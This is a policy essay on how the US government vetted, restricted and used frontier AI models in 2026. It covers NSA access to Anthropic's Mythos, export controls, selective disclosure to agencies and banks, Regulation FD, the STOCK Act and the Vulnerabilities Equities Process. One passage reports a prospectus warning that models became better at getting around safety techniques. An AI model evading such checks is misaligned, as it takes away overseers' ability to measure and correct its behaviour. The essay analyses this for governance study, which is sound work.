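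Much of the criticism is about the lack of rules. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Under an ordinary licensing law, an applicant would normally know what it had to prove, get reasons for a refusal and be able to appeal. Conner worries that a president could use the present arrangement to give one political party early access before an election, or to hold back a rival of a company in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but Conner argues that the secrecy would make it hard to find out if it did.

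Some people subject to the arrangement would prefer a licensing law. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed it to be unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism. So Anthropic objected mainly to how officials had used the power, and only partly to their having it.

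The administration replies that labs can decline. The order calls the framework voluntary, nobody has shown that it contains a penalty, and the White House denies approving releases. The strongest evidence for its position is that Anthropic began selling Fable 5 a week after the order without waiting for anyone's consent, which a company under a licensing system could not have done. The controls that followed were also based on a specific report about one product, and they ended within three weeks.

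### A lab that says no

The two positions imply different outcomes for a lab that refuses to take part. The lab loses at most some goodwill if participation is voluntary, but if the system amounts to licensing, the lab's model does not reach the market or does not stay there.

A lab could refuse to cooperate at several points. It might never ask whether its model is covered. The order sets no penalty for this, and the NSA director would have trouble judging a model the agency had never seen. The lab might refuse the 30 days of access, again with no penalty under the order. Or it might give access but then refuse to change the model, limit the launch or drop a partner. In each case, officials who wanted to stop the release would have to use a power that the order doesn't give them.

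In June, Commerce used a letter to restrict foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. A lab that received a similar letter might keep its American customers if it could verify its users' nationality, but it would lose its customers elsewhere and many of its own researchers, perhaps including some needed to fix the problem. Mayer Brown's account of the letter's legal weaknesses suggests that a lab would have a decent chance in court, and one of Anthropic's customers did sue. But the letter takes effect at once, so if the lab took a year to win its case, the model would be outdated by the time it could be sold freely again.

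If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request and lost its product the same week. This is the closest thing to a test of Conner's reading, and it supports that reading, but the government may have had other reasons to act. It had a report of a jailbreak and was already fighting the company in court over military contracts. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. A lab on good terms with the White House might have received another phone call instead of controls.

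OpenAI's case is clearer in one respect, because officials acted on the model's general ability and had no reported jailbreak to cite. But OpenAI complied, so its case does not show what would have happened if it had refused. The company had seen Anthropic lose two models a fortnight earlier. It said it had chosen the limited launch as the "strongest path to broader availability", which implies that it expected a worse outcome if it refused.

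On this evidence, the government could delay the release of a leading lab's most capable closed models in the summer of 2026, and could temporarily forbid one if it was willing to stretch export law. I think its power over Fable 5 was closer to a veto than a licence, since Anthropic released the model without asking and then had to withdraw it. GPT-5.6 came closer to licensing, because OpenAI waited for a go-ahead before selling it to the public. It is unknown whether labs still have to wait under the August framework. The best evidence that they don't would be a lab openly declining the review, releasing a comparable model and keeping it on sale, but no lab is known to have tried this.

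## What selective disclosure does to the gaps in knowledge

A private briefing informs officials without taking knowledge away from anyone else, but it still affects the people left out because they have to deal with others who know more than they do. A legislator may question an agency without knowing what the agency has heard. A hacker who finds one hospital well defended can move on to another that had no warning.

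Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows something relevant that another does not. Selective disclosure means giving important information to chosen recipients before, or instead of, everyone else. It reduces the asymmetry between a lab and the people it tells, but creates new ones between those people and everyone else.

| Knows more | Knows less | Example from 2026 | When the gap closed |
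|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Security agency | Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview and let the NSA use it | Narrowed by April |
| One agency | Another agency | The NSA had the model while CISA had only an account of it | June |
| Agency | Legislature | Top officials heard warnings in March, committee staff in April | Narrowed in April |
| Agency | Public | Officials could question Anthropic while the public had one leaked draft | 7 April for the main claim; most government test results are still secret |
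| Agency | Lab | The NSA may keep its assessment of a model from the developer | When officials choose |
| Favoured firm | Other firms | JPMorgan had the model while most British banks did not | Unclear |
| One state | Its allies | US agencies had Mythos while the EU's cyber agency had no access | September, and only in part |

The gap in which an agency knows more than the lab is new and comes from the June order's classified benchmark. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A lab can run its own tests, so it usually has a good idea of what the NSA found, but it cannot correct a mistake in an assessment it has never seen.

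When one agency lacks information, so do the organisations that rely on it. Axios noted in April that security teams at companies that run critical infrastructure have often looked to CISA for help deciding which threats to deal with first. At that point CISA could pass on only what Anthropic had told it.

### Banks and allies without the model

JPMorgan was one of Anthropic's first partners. Reuters reported that very few banks in Britain had Mythos, and that these were mainly the local operations of American lenders. A British bank without the model had worse tools than JPMorgan for defending itself against much the same attackers.

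Bank supervisors were divided in a similar way. Anthropic briefed the Bank of England but gave the European Central Bank no equivalent briefing, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). The European Central Bank instead held calls with banks' chief risk officers to find out how they were preparing for AI-powered attacks. In late April, Germany's central bank publicly urged the EU to demand access, according to The Next Web.

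Britain's AISI was able to test Mythos, while its German counterpart, the BSI, only had conversations with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that the BSI found these useful for understanding how the model worked. Although the conversations were a briefing of sorts, the BSI's head was still asking in public whether such tools would reach the open market.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after its release. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. An agency that waits months for access to one model can fall behind again when the next one arrives.

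A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls Europe's exclusion "a rational choice" and puts much of the blame on Europe. It argues that a lab has good reason to keep a model that can hack by itself out of the European market, where the AI Act would expose it to close scrutiny. This may explain some of the delay, but it does not fit Britain. An insider told Techzine that Britain's AISI, which has no regulatory powers, did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

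Offering access can also help a lab compete. While Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions use Mythos, OpenAI wrote to the European Commission to offer access to its own new model. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, spoke of making sure that Europe's institutions and utilities were "properly defended", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The offer probably made Europe safer, but it also made OpenAI look more helpful than Anthropic.

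### How much a lab's word is worth

Officials who get only a briefing have to decide how much of it to believe. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender can send without expense or penalty and the receiver cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a well-informed sender talks to a receiver whose decision affects them both, the sender reveals only which part of a range the truth falls in.

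Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and officials start out thinking every value equally likely. They want their response to match the danger. The lab wants a response 10 points stronger, because alarm brings it attention and contracts. Each side's dissatisfaction with a response grows with the square of its distance from the one that side wants.

If officials believed exact numbers, the lab would add 10 to each one. Officials would learn to subtract 10, the lab would add more, and the numbers would soon carry no information. But two vaguer messages, "below 30" and "above 30", can remain credible. Officials respond to the first as if the danger were 15 and to the second as if it were 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A lab whose model is at 30 would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no reason to prefer one message over the other. A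 lab whose model is above or below 30 does better by sending the true message.

If the lab instead fears that officials will delay its product, it wants a response 10 points weaker than the danger warrants, and the dividing line moves to 70. Officials learn most when a lab speaks against its own interest, as when a lab that wants alarm says "below 30" or one that fears delay says "above 70". Once the lab wants a response 25 or more points away from the right one, in either direction, officials learn nothing from what it says.

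The result is less bleak when interests overlap. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything truthfully if sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, while talk conveys nothing if their interests are completely opposed. Labs and security agencies are somewhere in between. Neither wants criminals to shut down a power grid, so officials should take a grave warning seriously even if they doubt the details.

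Officials have a harder time correcting for a lab's bias when they don't know which way it leans. In the spring, when Anthropic wanted a hearing in Washington, it told officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks much more likely. In June, when its newest products were under threat, it said the flaws exposed by a jailbreak were minor. Each claim suited the company at the time, though both may well be true, since the first was about what a model could do and the second was about a gap in another model's safeguards.

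The June export controls gave every lab more reason to understate its models' abilities. One analyst told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). There is no evidence that a lab has since played down a model's abilities in a private briefing, but such evidence would be hard for anyone who wasn't there to find.

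Real briefings are not entirely cheap talk. Knowingly lying to federal officials can be a crime, independent testing can expose a false claim, and a lab that expects to brief the same people next year has a reputation to protect. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and information that a sender can withhold but not falsify at the other. A score on a named test is closer to information that can't be falsified, while a forecast about next year's cyberattacks is closer to cheap talk because it can turn out wrong without anyone having lied.

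### When silence is suspicious

In theory, a company needs little outside pressure to disclose information that it cannot falsify. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument, usually called unravelling, in 1981.

Imagine 20 labs whose safeguards score between 1 and 10 on a reliable test, with two labs at each score. Each lab can publish its true score or say nothing. If all of them say nothing, customers assume the average, 5.5, so every lab with a 6 or better gains by publishing. Once they do, customers know that the silent labs score 5 or less, 3 on average, so the labs with a 4 or a 5 publish too. This continues until only the two labs with a score of 1 are silent, and customers can infer their score from their silence.

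The argument depends on customers knowing that a silent lab could have published its score. Suppose that one lab in each pair has given its score to a security agency and promised not to publish it, and that nobody outside knows which labs have done so. As before, the free labs scoring 6 or more publish first. But the ten labs bound to secrecy include some with high scores, which raise the average of the silent group. After the free lab with a 5 has published, 14 labs remain silent, with an average score of about 4.6. The free labs with scores from 1 to 4 now look better by staying silent, so the unravelling stops.

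Nobody can punish these labs for their silence without also punishing labs that kept quiet because they had promised to. Outsiders also often don't know whether a lab has told an agency anything, so a lab that has shared every worrying result with the NSA can look the same in public as one that has shared none. Outsiders can't learn any more from officials' silence, because officials may have found nothing wrong, or they may have found something and classified it.

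The leading labs publish a lot about their models, so the problem is mainly what their reports leave out. If a rule fixed in advance what every developer had to publish, people would notice when a report was missing. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers publish summaries of their tests for the most serious dangers, a system card with each release of a covered model, and a risk report at least every six months. It would also help if labs or agencies published the date and general subject of each briefing, even if the contents had to stay secret.

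### A hospital's 5 per cent risk

An invented example illustrates the harm of being left out. A hospital can spend 1 unit on precautions against a new model, such as extra staff to install patches. If the model is dangerous and the hospital has done nothing, it loses 10 units. Precautions prevent the whole loss. The hospital thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous.

Without better information, the hospital sensibly does nothing, because precautions cost 1 and doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.5 (5 per cent of 10). If it knew it would hear the truth in time, it would spend 1 only when the model was dangerous, an expected cost of 0.05. Advance knowledge is therefore worth 0.45 to the hospital.

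A hospital gains the 0.45 only if it hears the news. If 1,000 hospitals are in this position and a lab or agency tells 50 of them, the total gain is 22.5, compared with 450 if it told them all. The other 950 may end up worse off than before, because attackers who find the first 50 well protected could concentrate on them.

The bias in a lab's briefing reduces the gain:

| What the lab does | Gain to a hospital that hears from it |
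|---|---|
| Describes every model correctly | 0.45 |
| Also calls one safe model in five dangerous | 0.26 |
| Calls half of the dangerous models safe | 0.225 |

If the lab raised the alarm about almost half of all safe models, the hospital would do just as well to ignore it.

Secrecy also makes the absence of a warning uninformative. If a lab reliably warned the public about every dangerous model, a hospital that heard no warning could relax. When the lab warns only those on a list, the hospital has no such reassurance, because it might not be on the list, and it still faces a 5 per cent risk.

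The example makes information look more useful than it often is. A hospital without the staff to install patches gains nothing from a warning. Most hospitals also got the general warning about Mythos Preview on 7 April. They lacked the model and the details of flaws in the software they used, and somebody else usually had to repair those flaws.

### What Regulation FD forbids

In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, responded to selective disclosure with Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure". Many listed companies had been giving stock analysts and large investors early word of important news, such as poor earnings. Those who received it could trade before the price moved, at the expense of everyone else.

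The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which adopted the rule, gives a second reason for it. Managers could use information as a "commodity" to win favour. Analysts felt pressure to write positively about a company so that they would keep hearing from it, and companies reportedly shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings. An official who relies on a lab for early news of its models is in a similar position to these analysts.

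The rule applies to nonpublic information that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company that deliberately gives such information to certain people must publish it at the same time. If the company does so by accident, it must publish the information promptly, within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

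eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the current text, lists the people it covers:

- brokers and dealers;
- investment advisers and large investment managers;
- investment funds;
- the company's own shareholders, if they are likely to trade on the news.

Staff and affiliates of the first three groups count as well. But a company may share the information privately with any of these people if they expressly agree to keep it confidential.

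Security agencies are not on the list of recipients the SEC's rule covers. The first draft covered disclosure to anyone outside the company, but the SEC narrowed it to people likely to trade or to advise others on trading after commenters objected that it would interfere with ordinary contacts with customers, suppliers and regulators. The SEC wrote that the rule should not interfere with "communications to government agencies". That makes sense for a rule meant to protect investors, and a bank regulator could hardly do its job if banks had to publish every private conversation with it.

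Companies also warned that they would stop talking for fear of breaking the rule. In response, the SEC ruled out private lawsuits under Regulation FD and excused honest mistakes about what was material, but it did not accept that the risk justified leaving selective disclosure alone. The same objection would apply to a rule that made labs publish whatever they tell the NSA.

### Officials who own shares

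Regulation FD restricts the company that gives out information, while U.S. Congress' *STOCK Act* (2012) covers federal officials who receive it. The Act confirms that members of Congress, their staff and executive branch employees are subject to the ban on insider trading, which means trading on important nonpublic information in breach of a duty. Under the Act, they owe that duty to the government and the country's citizens for anything they learn through their official positions. An official who heard in a briefing that a model was about to go on sale, or that the government was about to block it, could not lawfully trade the lab's shares based on that information. The same would apply to shares in a software company whose product the model could break into.

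For executive branch staff, this mostly confirmed existing law. JD Supra cites Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the US drug regulator whom prosecutors charged in 2011 with trading on drug approvals before they were public. But no member of Congress had been prosecuted under the Act, according to the law firm Willkie, although authorities investigated several over trades made in early 2020.

The Act also requires the president, members of Congress and senior officials to report their trades within 30 days of learning of them, and no later than 45 days after the trade. Suppose a senior official is briefed on a model on 1 March and buys shares the next day. The public should know about the purchase by 16 April. But reporting trades works much less well when briefings are secret, because a reader who doesn't know about the briefing has no reason to find the purchase suspicious.

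The Act also does not cover officials of allied governments, though their own countries may have similar laws. It required a study of "political intelligence", information gathered from conversations with officials and sold to investors, but did not restrict the business.

### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic was a private company when it briefed officials on Mythos Preview. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to InsiderPrint's *Anthropic Goes Public. Now Its Safety Promise Goes on Trial* (2026), and Regulation FD now applies to it. The company can still brief the NSA, CISA or a congressional committee in private. It can also warn a hospital, since the rule does not normally cover that kind of recipient.

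Anthropic has to be more careful with financial firms. The SEC lists "new products or discoveries" among the things a company should review for materiality, and an important new Anthropic model could easily qualify. The SEC's selective disclosure rule probably covers disclosures to JPMorgan, which has brokerage and fund-management businesses. Anthropic could still give JPMorgan's security team early access under a confidentiality agreement. But if it loosened its partners' confidentiality terms again, as it did in the spring, it would need to make sure they still covered material news about the model itself.

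Information can also reach traders through the government. If officials today held a meeting like the one with bank chiefs in April, they could share unpublished news about an Anthropic model with firms that may trade Anthropic's shares. Regulation FD applies to the company and people acting on its behalf, so it would not normally cover officials who held such a meeting on their own initiative. A banker who traded on the news might still violate insider-trading law, depending on how the banker got it and what duties came with it.

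Listing has made some of Anthropic's public statements more credible. A company can be sued over false statements in its prospectus, so investors have more reason to believe it than officials have to believe a slide in a private meeting. The prospectus is frank in places. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".

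Securities law, however, measures importance by what would matter to an investor. If a model found a flaw in one hospital's record system, the discovery would probably not move Anthropic's share price. The company could then keep it from the public without breaking Regulation FD, even though the hospital would have far more use for the information than any shareholder.

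## When the agency that is warned is also a user

An agency that learns of a flaw in a hospital's record system can tell the software's maker, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to break into foreign networks that run the same software. Once the maker patches the flaw, the agency can no longer use it, but until then the hospital is exposed to any other hacker who finds it. An agency that hears early about a model able to find hundreds of such flaws has the same choice on a larger scale.

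The NSA faces an acute form of this conflict because it has to defend American systems and spy on foreign ones, and both often run the same products. In January 2020 it reported a severe flaw in Windows 10 to Microsoft so that the company could fix it (Hackett, 2020, *The NSA patches up its reputation with a gift to Microsoft*, Fortune). It warned that skilled attackers would understand the flaw "very quickly", according to Security Magazine.

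The National Security Agency's reputation had suffered because a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked a collection of its secret attack tools (Dark Reading, 2017). Hackers then used stolen government tools in large attacks in the United States and abroad (The Washington Times, 2017). One of these attacks, WannaCry, disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

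Spy agencies also lose capabilities when the government reports flaws. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an official as saying that the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws.

### How long a flaw is worth keeping

Suppose an agency uses a secret flaw to gather intelligence worth 4 units a month, and a rival who had the same flaw would do 20 units of damage a month in the agency's own country. A patch would end both the intelligence and the damage. The agency should then keep the flaw secret only while the chance that a rival has it is below 20 per cent (4 divided by 20).

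If a rival has a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw in any month, the chance that it has found the flaw passes 20 per cent after a little over four months. If a new AI model raises the monthly chance to 20 per cent, the agency should report the flaw within a month. But an agency that counts only half of the damage, because hospitals and companies suffer the rest, would keep the flaw secret for about ten months at the 5 per cent rate and more than two months at the 20 per cent rate.

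The numbers are invented, but they show why early access makes the conflict worse. Before a model's release, few rivals can find software flaws as well as the agency can, so the flaws it finds are unusually safe to keep secret. Software makers also gain the most from hearing about the flaws then, because they could fix them before similar models spread. Once rivals have such models, the agency has much less reason to keep the flaws secret.

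### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government decides which flaws to disclose through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which began under President Obama. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. The Trump administration published an unclassified charter for the process on 15 November 2017. Under the charter, a flaw goes through five steps:

1. An agency that learns of a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known submits a description, the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. The submission goes to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
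2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with a stake have five business days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, experts from the agencies concerned have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides. Its members come from ten departments and offices, including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA, and it normally meets monthly. It seeks consensus but can vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
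5. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, the agency that submitted it normally tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the government keeps the flaw, the agencies reconsider the decision every year.

The agencies have to weigh four kinds of interest. The defensive considerations include how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do with the flaw, how likely someone else is to find it, and whether users would install a patch. The agencies weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and consider whether they could get the same information another way. They also consider the consequences for American companies and for relations with other countries.

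The charter favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The agencies can also compromise, for example by publishing advice that protects users without revealing the flaw, or by warning allied governments in secret.

If nobody objects, the maker could hear about a flaw within 13 business days of its submission. A disputed flaw could take about two months, even without an appeal. The government's head start under the June order is only 30 days, so a lab's other partners could have a model before the board rules on a flaw that the NSA used the model to find on the first day.

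The process gives civilian departments a say that they would not have if the NSA decided alone, but they can only discuss flaws that somebody submits. The public also learns very little about the results. An unclassified government report for 2023 gives the number of disclosed flaws as 39, including ten that the agencies had first considered in earlier years, but omits the number they kept secret.

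Thirty-nine is a small number by the standards of 2026. Through most of 2025, reported AI-discovered flaws numbered in the single or double digits, according to the IAPS policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, then found more than 500, and Mythos Preview soon found many times that number.

Ten departments that meet monthly can't debate thousands of flaws one by one. The obvious remedy is to disclose every flaw automatically unless an agency makes a specific case for keeping it secret, which would fit the charter's preference for disclosure.

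Automatic disclosure would still miss flaws that nobody has confirmed. An agency has to submit a flaw once it decides that it qualifies, but a model can produce long lists of possible flaws that staff have not checked. An agency could check the ones that look useful for spying and leave the rest unchecked. There is no evidence that the NSA does this, but the rule was written for flaws that people found slowly and by hand, and it does little to discourage the practice.

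### Flaws found under a nondisclosure agreement

Even a confirmed flaw might not go through the normal process if an agency found it with a model it holds under a nondisclosure agreement. Under the charter, nondisclosure and other agreements with companies or foreign partners can limit what the government may disclose. An agency records these excepted flaws internally and reports them directly to the board's chair. The other members learn how many there are, and a classified annex details the exception.

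Whether the exception applies to a flaw found with Mythos depends on what the NSA's contract covers, and the terms of the agency's access are unknown. If the contract protects only information about the model, such as how it works, a flaw that the model finds in Windows should go through the normal process. The flaw is in Microsoft's product, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to keep it secret. But if the contract also covers the model's outputs or test results, the NSA could argue that the exception applies.

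An earlier case shows how a contract can keep an agency from reporting a flaw it has used. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details and so did not know enough to report it.

That excuse would be weaker for the NSA, which would normally see the flaws its own staff found with a model. It is unclear whether Anthropic's looser confidentiality terms for its partners also covered the NSA. A lab could settle the question by adding a sentence saying that nothing in the contract prevents the government from reporting a flaw to the software's maker. Officials would have little reason to object, because the sentence would not restrict them.

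### Microsoft's early notices

In June 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft told American intelligence agencies about flaws in its software before it publicly released a fix (quoted in Schneier, 2013, *The US Uses Vulnerability Data for Offensive Purposes*). Two people familiar with the process said the agencies could use the information to protect government computers or to break into those of terrorists and military enemies. Two US officials said Microsoft and other companies knew that such alerts let the government exploit software sold to foreign governments. Microsoft did not ask how the government used the alerts, and officials could not have told it.

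Microsoft replied that the notices gave the government an early start on protecting itself, according to The Next Web's *Bloomberg* (2013). That is a good reason to send them, and it is compatible with the officials' account, since a recipient can use a notice for attack even if the company sent it for defence.

But the evidence is thin. All four of Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the quoted passages do not identify a flaw that the government exploited before the patch came out. Schneier noted that there was no word on whether companies would delay a patch if the government asked. The reports support the modest conclusion that a company can give an agency a short opportunity to attack without intending to or ever finding out whether the agency took it.

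Labs that brief the NSA today know more about the risk than Microsoft could claim to know in 2013. Officials have since told reporters that the agency is trying out Anthropic's model for offence as well as defence.

### China's 48-hour rule

China went much further by making early notice compulsory. Since September 2021, companies doing business there have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. In effect, officials learn of nearly every reported flaw while it can still be exploited.

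*Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), found that the ministry must then share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency team. The emergency team runs its own database, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence service) and a military contractor connected to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer.

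The government punished at least one company that seems to have reported a flaw to the software's maker first. In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used open-source software, to the people who maintain it. According to the Atlantic Council, the ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

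Microsoft wrote in *Nation-state cyberattacks become more brazen as authoritarian leaders ramp up aggression* (2022) that China's collection of secret flaws appeared to have grown after the law. SecurityWeek quotes the company's full report that year as saying that the increased use of such flaws by China-based hackers "likely reflects" the first full year of the rule.

That is weak evidence of cause and effect. Cary and Del Rosso pointed out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. China had also been trying to collect more flaws since at least 2017, when it stopped its experts from travelling to foreign hacking competitions, so some increase might have happened anyway.

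Later figures do not show a steady rise. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts the flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available. Google's threat researchers linked 12 of these to Chinese espionage groups in 2023 and at least ten in 2025, about twice the 2024 number. These groups had been the most active state users of such flaws for nearly a decade, including several years before the rule.

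The counts can't rule out an effect either. They cover only attacks that somebody detected and traced to a country, and a state with a larger stock might use it more carefully or save it for a war.

The evidence that Chinese intelligence takes advantage of early notice is stronger than the evidence that the 2021 rule increased hacking. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security was delaying the publication of critical flaws in a database it ran so that hackers could use them. By 2023, 151 private companies were also supplying the ministry with at least 1,955 flaws a year under a separate arrangement. Cary and Del Rosso thought officials almost certainly assessed these flaws for offensive use.

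The rule may also have hurt defenders. After it took effect, the emergency team disclosed fewer flaws in its database, and in 2022 it almost entirely stopped publishing on industrial control systems, which run facilities such as power plants. Cary and Del Rosso thought the team was probably waiting for patches, a more innocent reason than hoarding, but the operators of those systems still got fewer warnings.

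In July 2025 Microsoft limited the early notices it gave to security companies in countries that require reports to the government, after investigating whether a leak had led to attacks on its SharePoint software, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reported that at least a dozen Chinese companies in the programme had learned about patches at least 24 hours before the public. The leak was only suspected, but Microsoft evidently considered a company's legal duty to report to its government reason enough to tell it less.

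In the American system, by contrast, companies report flaws voluntarily, and the VEP gives officials who want a flaw fixed a formal chance to argue for it. But in China, a report meant for defenders can reach hackers through ordinary sharing between agencies, and an American lab that briefs one agency can't easily control where its information goes either.

### What the NSA has done with Mythos

*NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that by early May 2026 the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's software and comparing it with its other tools for the task. Such a test serves both of the agency's missions, because Microsoft's products run on the computers of the Pentagon and of many foreign governments, and the search for a flaw is the same for either mission.

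Microsoft was also using Mythos to search its own code for flaws. ProPublica reported that dozens of the company's engineers and managers met in mid-May to discuss what the model was finding. Any flaw the NSA kept secret was therefore less valuable, since Microsoft might find and patch it. It is unclear whether the agency disclosed the flaws it found. If it did not, smaller software makers without access to the model had to find flaws in their own code without its help.

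Reports of offensive use followed in June, including one summarised by Semafor. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use the model for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the model.

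In August current and former officials gave the New York Times the fullest account so far, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without the model. A recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

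These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, but they agree with one another and are consistent with the NSA's public statements. In August, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to all the models and described an effort to use them as well as test them. He did not say which models the agency already had, or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. According to DiMolfetta, a national security directive issued in June had required intelligence and defence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.

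DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. The difference matters for oversight because a lab that runs the service can usually keep records of how customers use it, so it might notice that an agency was collecting flaws in hospital software. If the agency runs its own copy, the lab may see none of this activity. The NSA would have good reason to prefer its own copy, because a lab's records of the NSA's searches would be valuable to foreign spies.

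Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute in June. An agency that depends on a lab's product has a stake in keeping it available, which is awkward if the agency also has to judge whether the product is safe.

### The "knife fight" over testing

By May 2026 officials were fighting over which part of the government should test new models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes a person who called the dispute a "knife fight". The Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed an evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence, while Commerce officials wanted to keep the work at CAISI.

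Commerce then lost influence. According to CNN, the White House told CAISI to delete its May announcement of new testing agreements, and officials later kept the centre out of meetings with other agencies. The June order made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are covered.

The case for having the NSA test AI models starts with its skill. Its staff break into well-defended networks, so they can tell whether a model's attack would work against a real target. They also know things about foreign hackers that civilian testers can't easily learn, such as which flaws a rival service is already using. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body, had to evaluate a model that could hack by itself before it was released.

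Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, gave the best-known defence of the agency's access. Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) quotes him on giving the NSA the most capable hacking tools: "it would be insane not to do that". He has a point, because an agency that had never used such a model would struggle to defend anyone against it. But Himes was defending the NSA's access, not arguing that it should be in charge of testing, and he thought the Commerce Department should also have a role.

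One argument for a civilian tester is that AI affects far more than cybersecurity. For this reason, Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, argues that intelligence agencies should help to assess models but should not be solely responsible for it. The NSA, for example, is an unlikely place to find experts on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

There are practical reasons too. Some people in the administration told CNN that CAISI was the only agency with the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. A lab's engineers need to know what a tester found in order to fix it, but most have no security clearance. Even Senator Budd, who praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise", wanted it to work with CAISI.

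Unlike a civilian tester, the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it can gain from keeping a flaw secret. The government may get each model that the NSA's director designates as covered before a lab's other partners do. An agency that wants access to every model therefore has a reason to set the threshold low. Outsiders could not infer much about its motives from a low threshold, because that might be the cautious choice too.

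Giving the tests to CAISI would not by itself keep intelligence services away from the models, because a civilian institute can be a convenient way for them to get access. The NSA already works with CAISI, according to CNN's sources. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Separating the testers from the hackers

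The NSA could also keep testing models but separate the people who evaluate them from those who use them. An evaluation team would have its own copy of an unreleased model and would, by default, report the flaws it found to software makers. Colleagues who run foreign operations could ask for an exception through the VEP but could not see the team's results in the meantime.

The NSA's present structure makes this difficult. The obvious place for such a team is its cybersecurity directorate, but Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* describes the directorate as focused on both intelligence collection and cyber-defence. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged its defensive and spying directorates in 2016, on the theory that each side learns from the other. The best evaluators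 may well be people who used to break into networks for a living and expect to return to that work.

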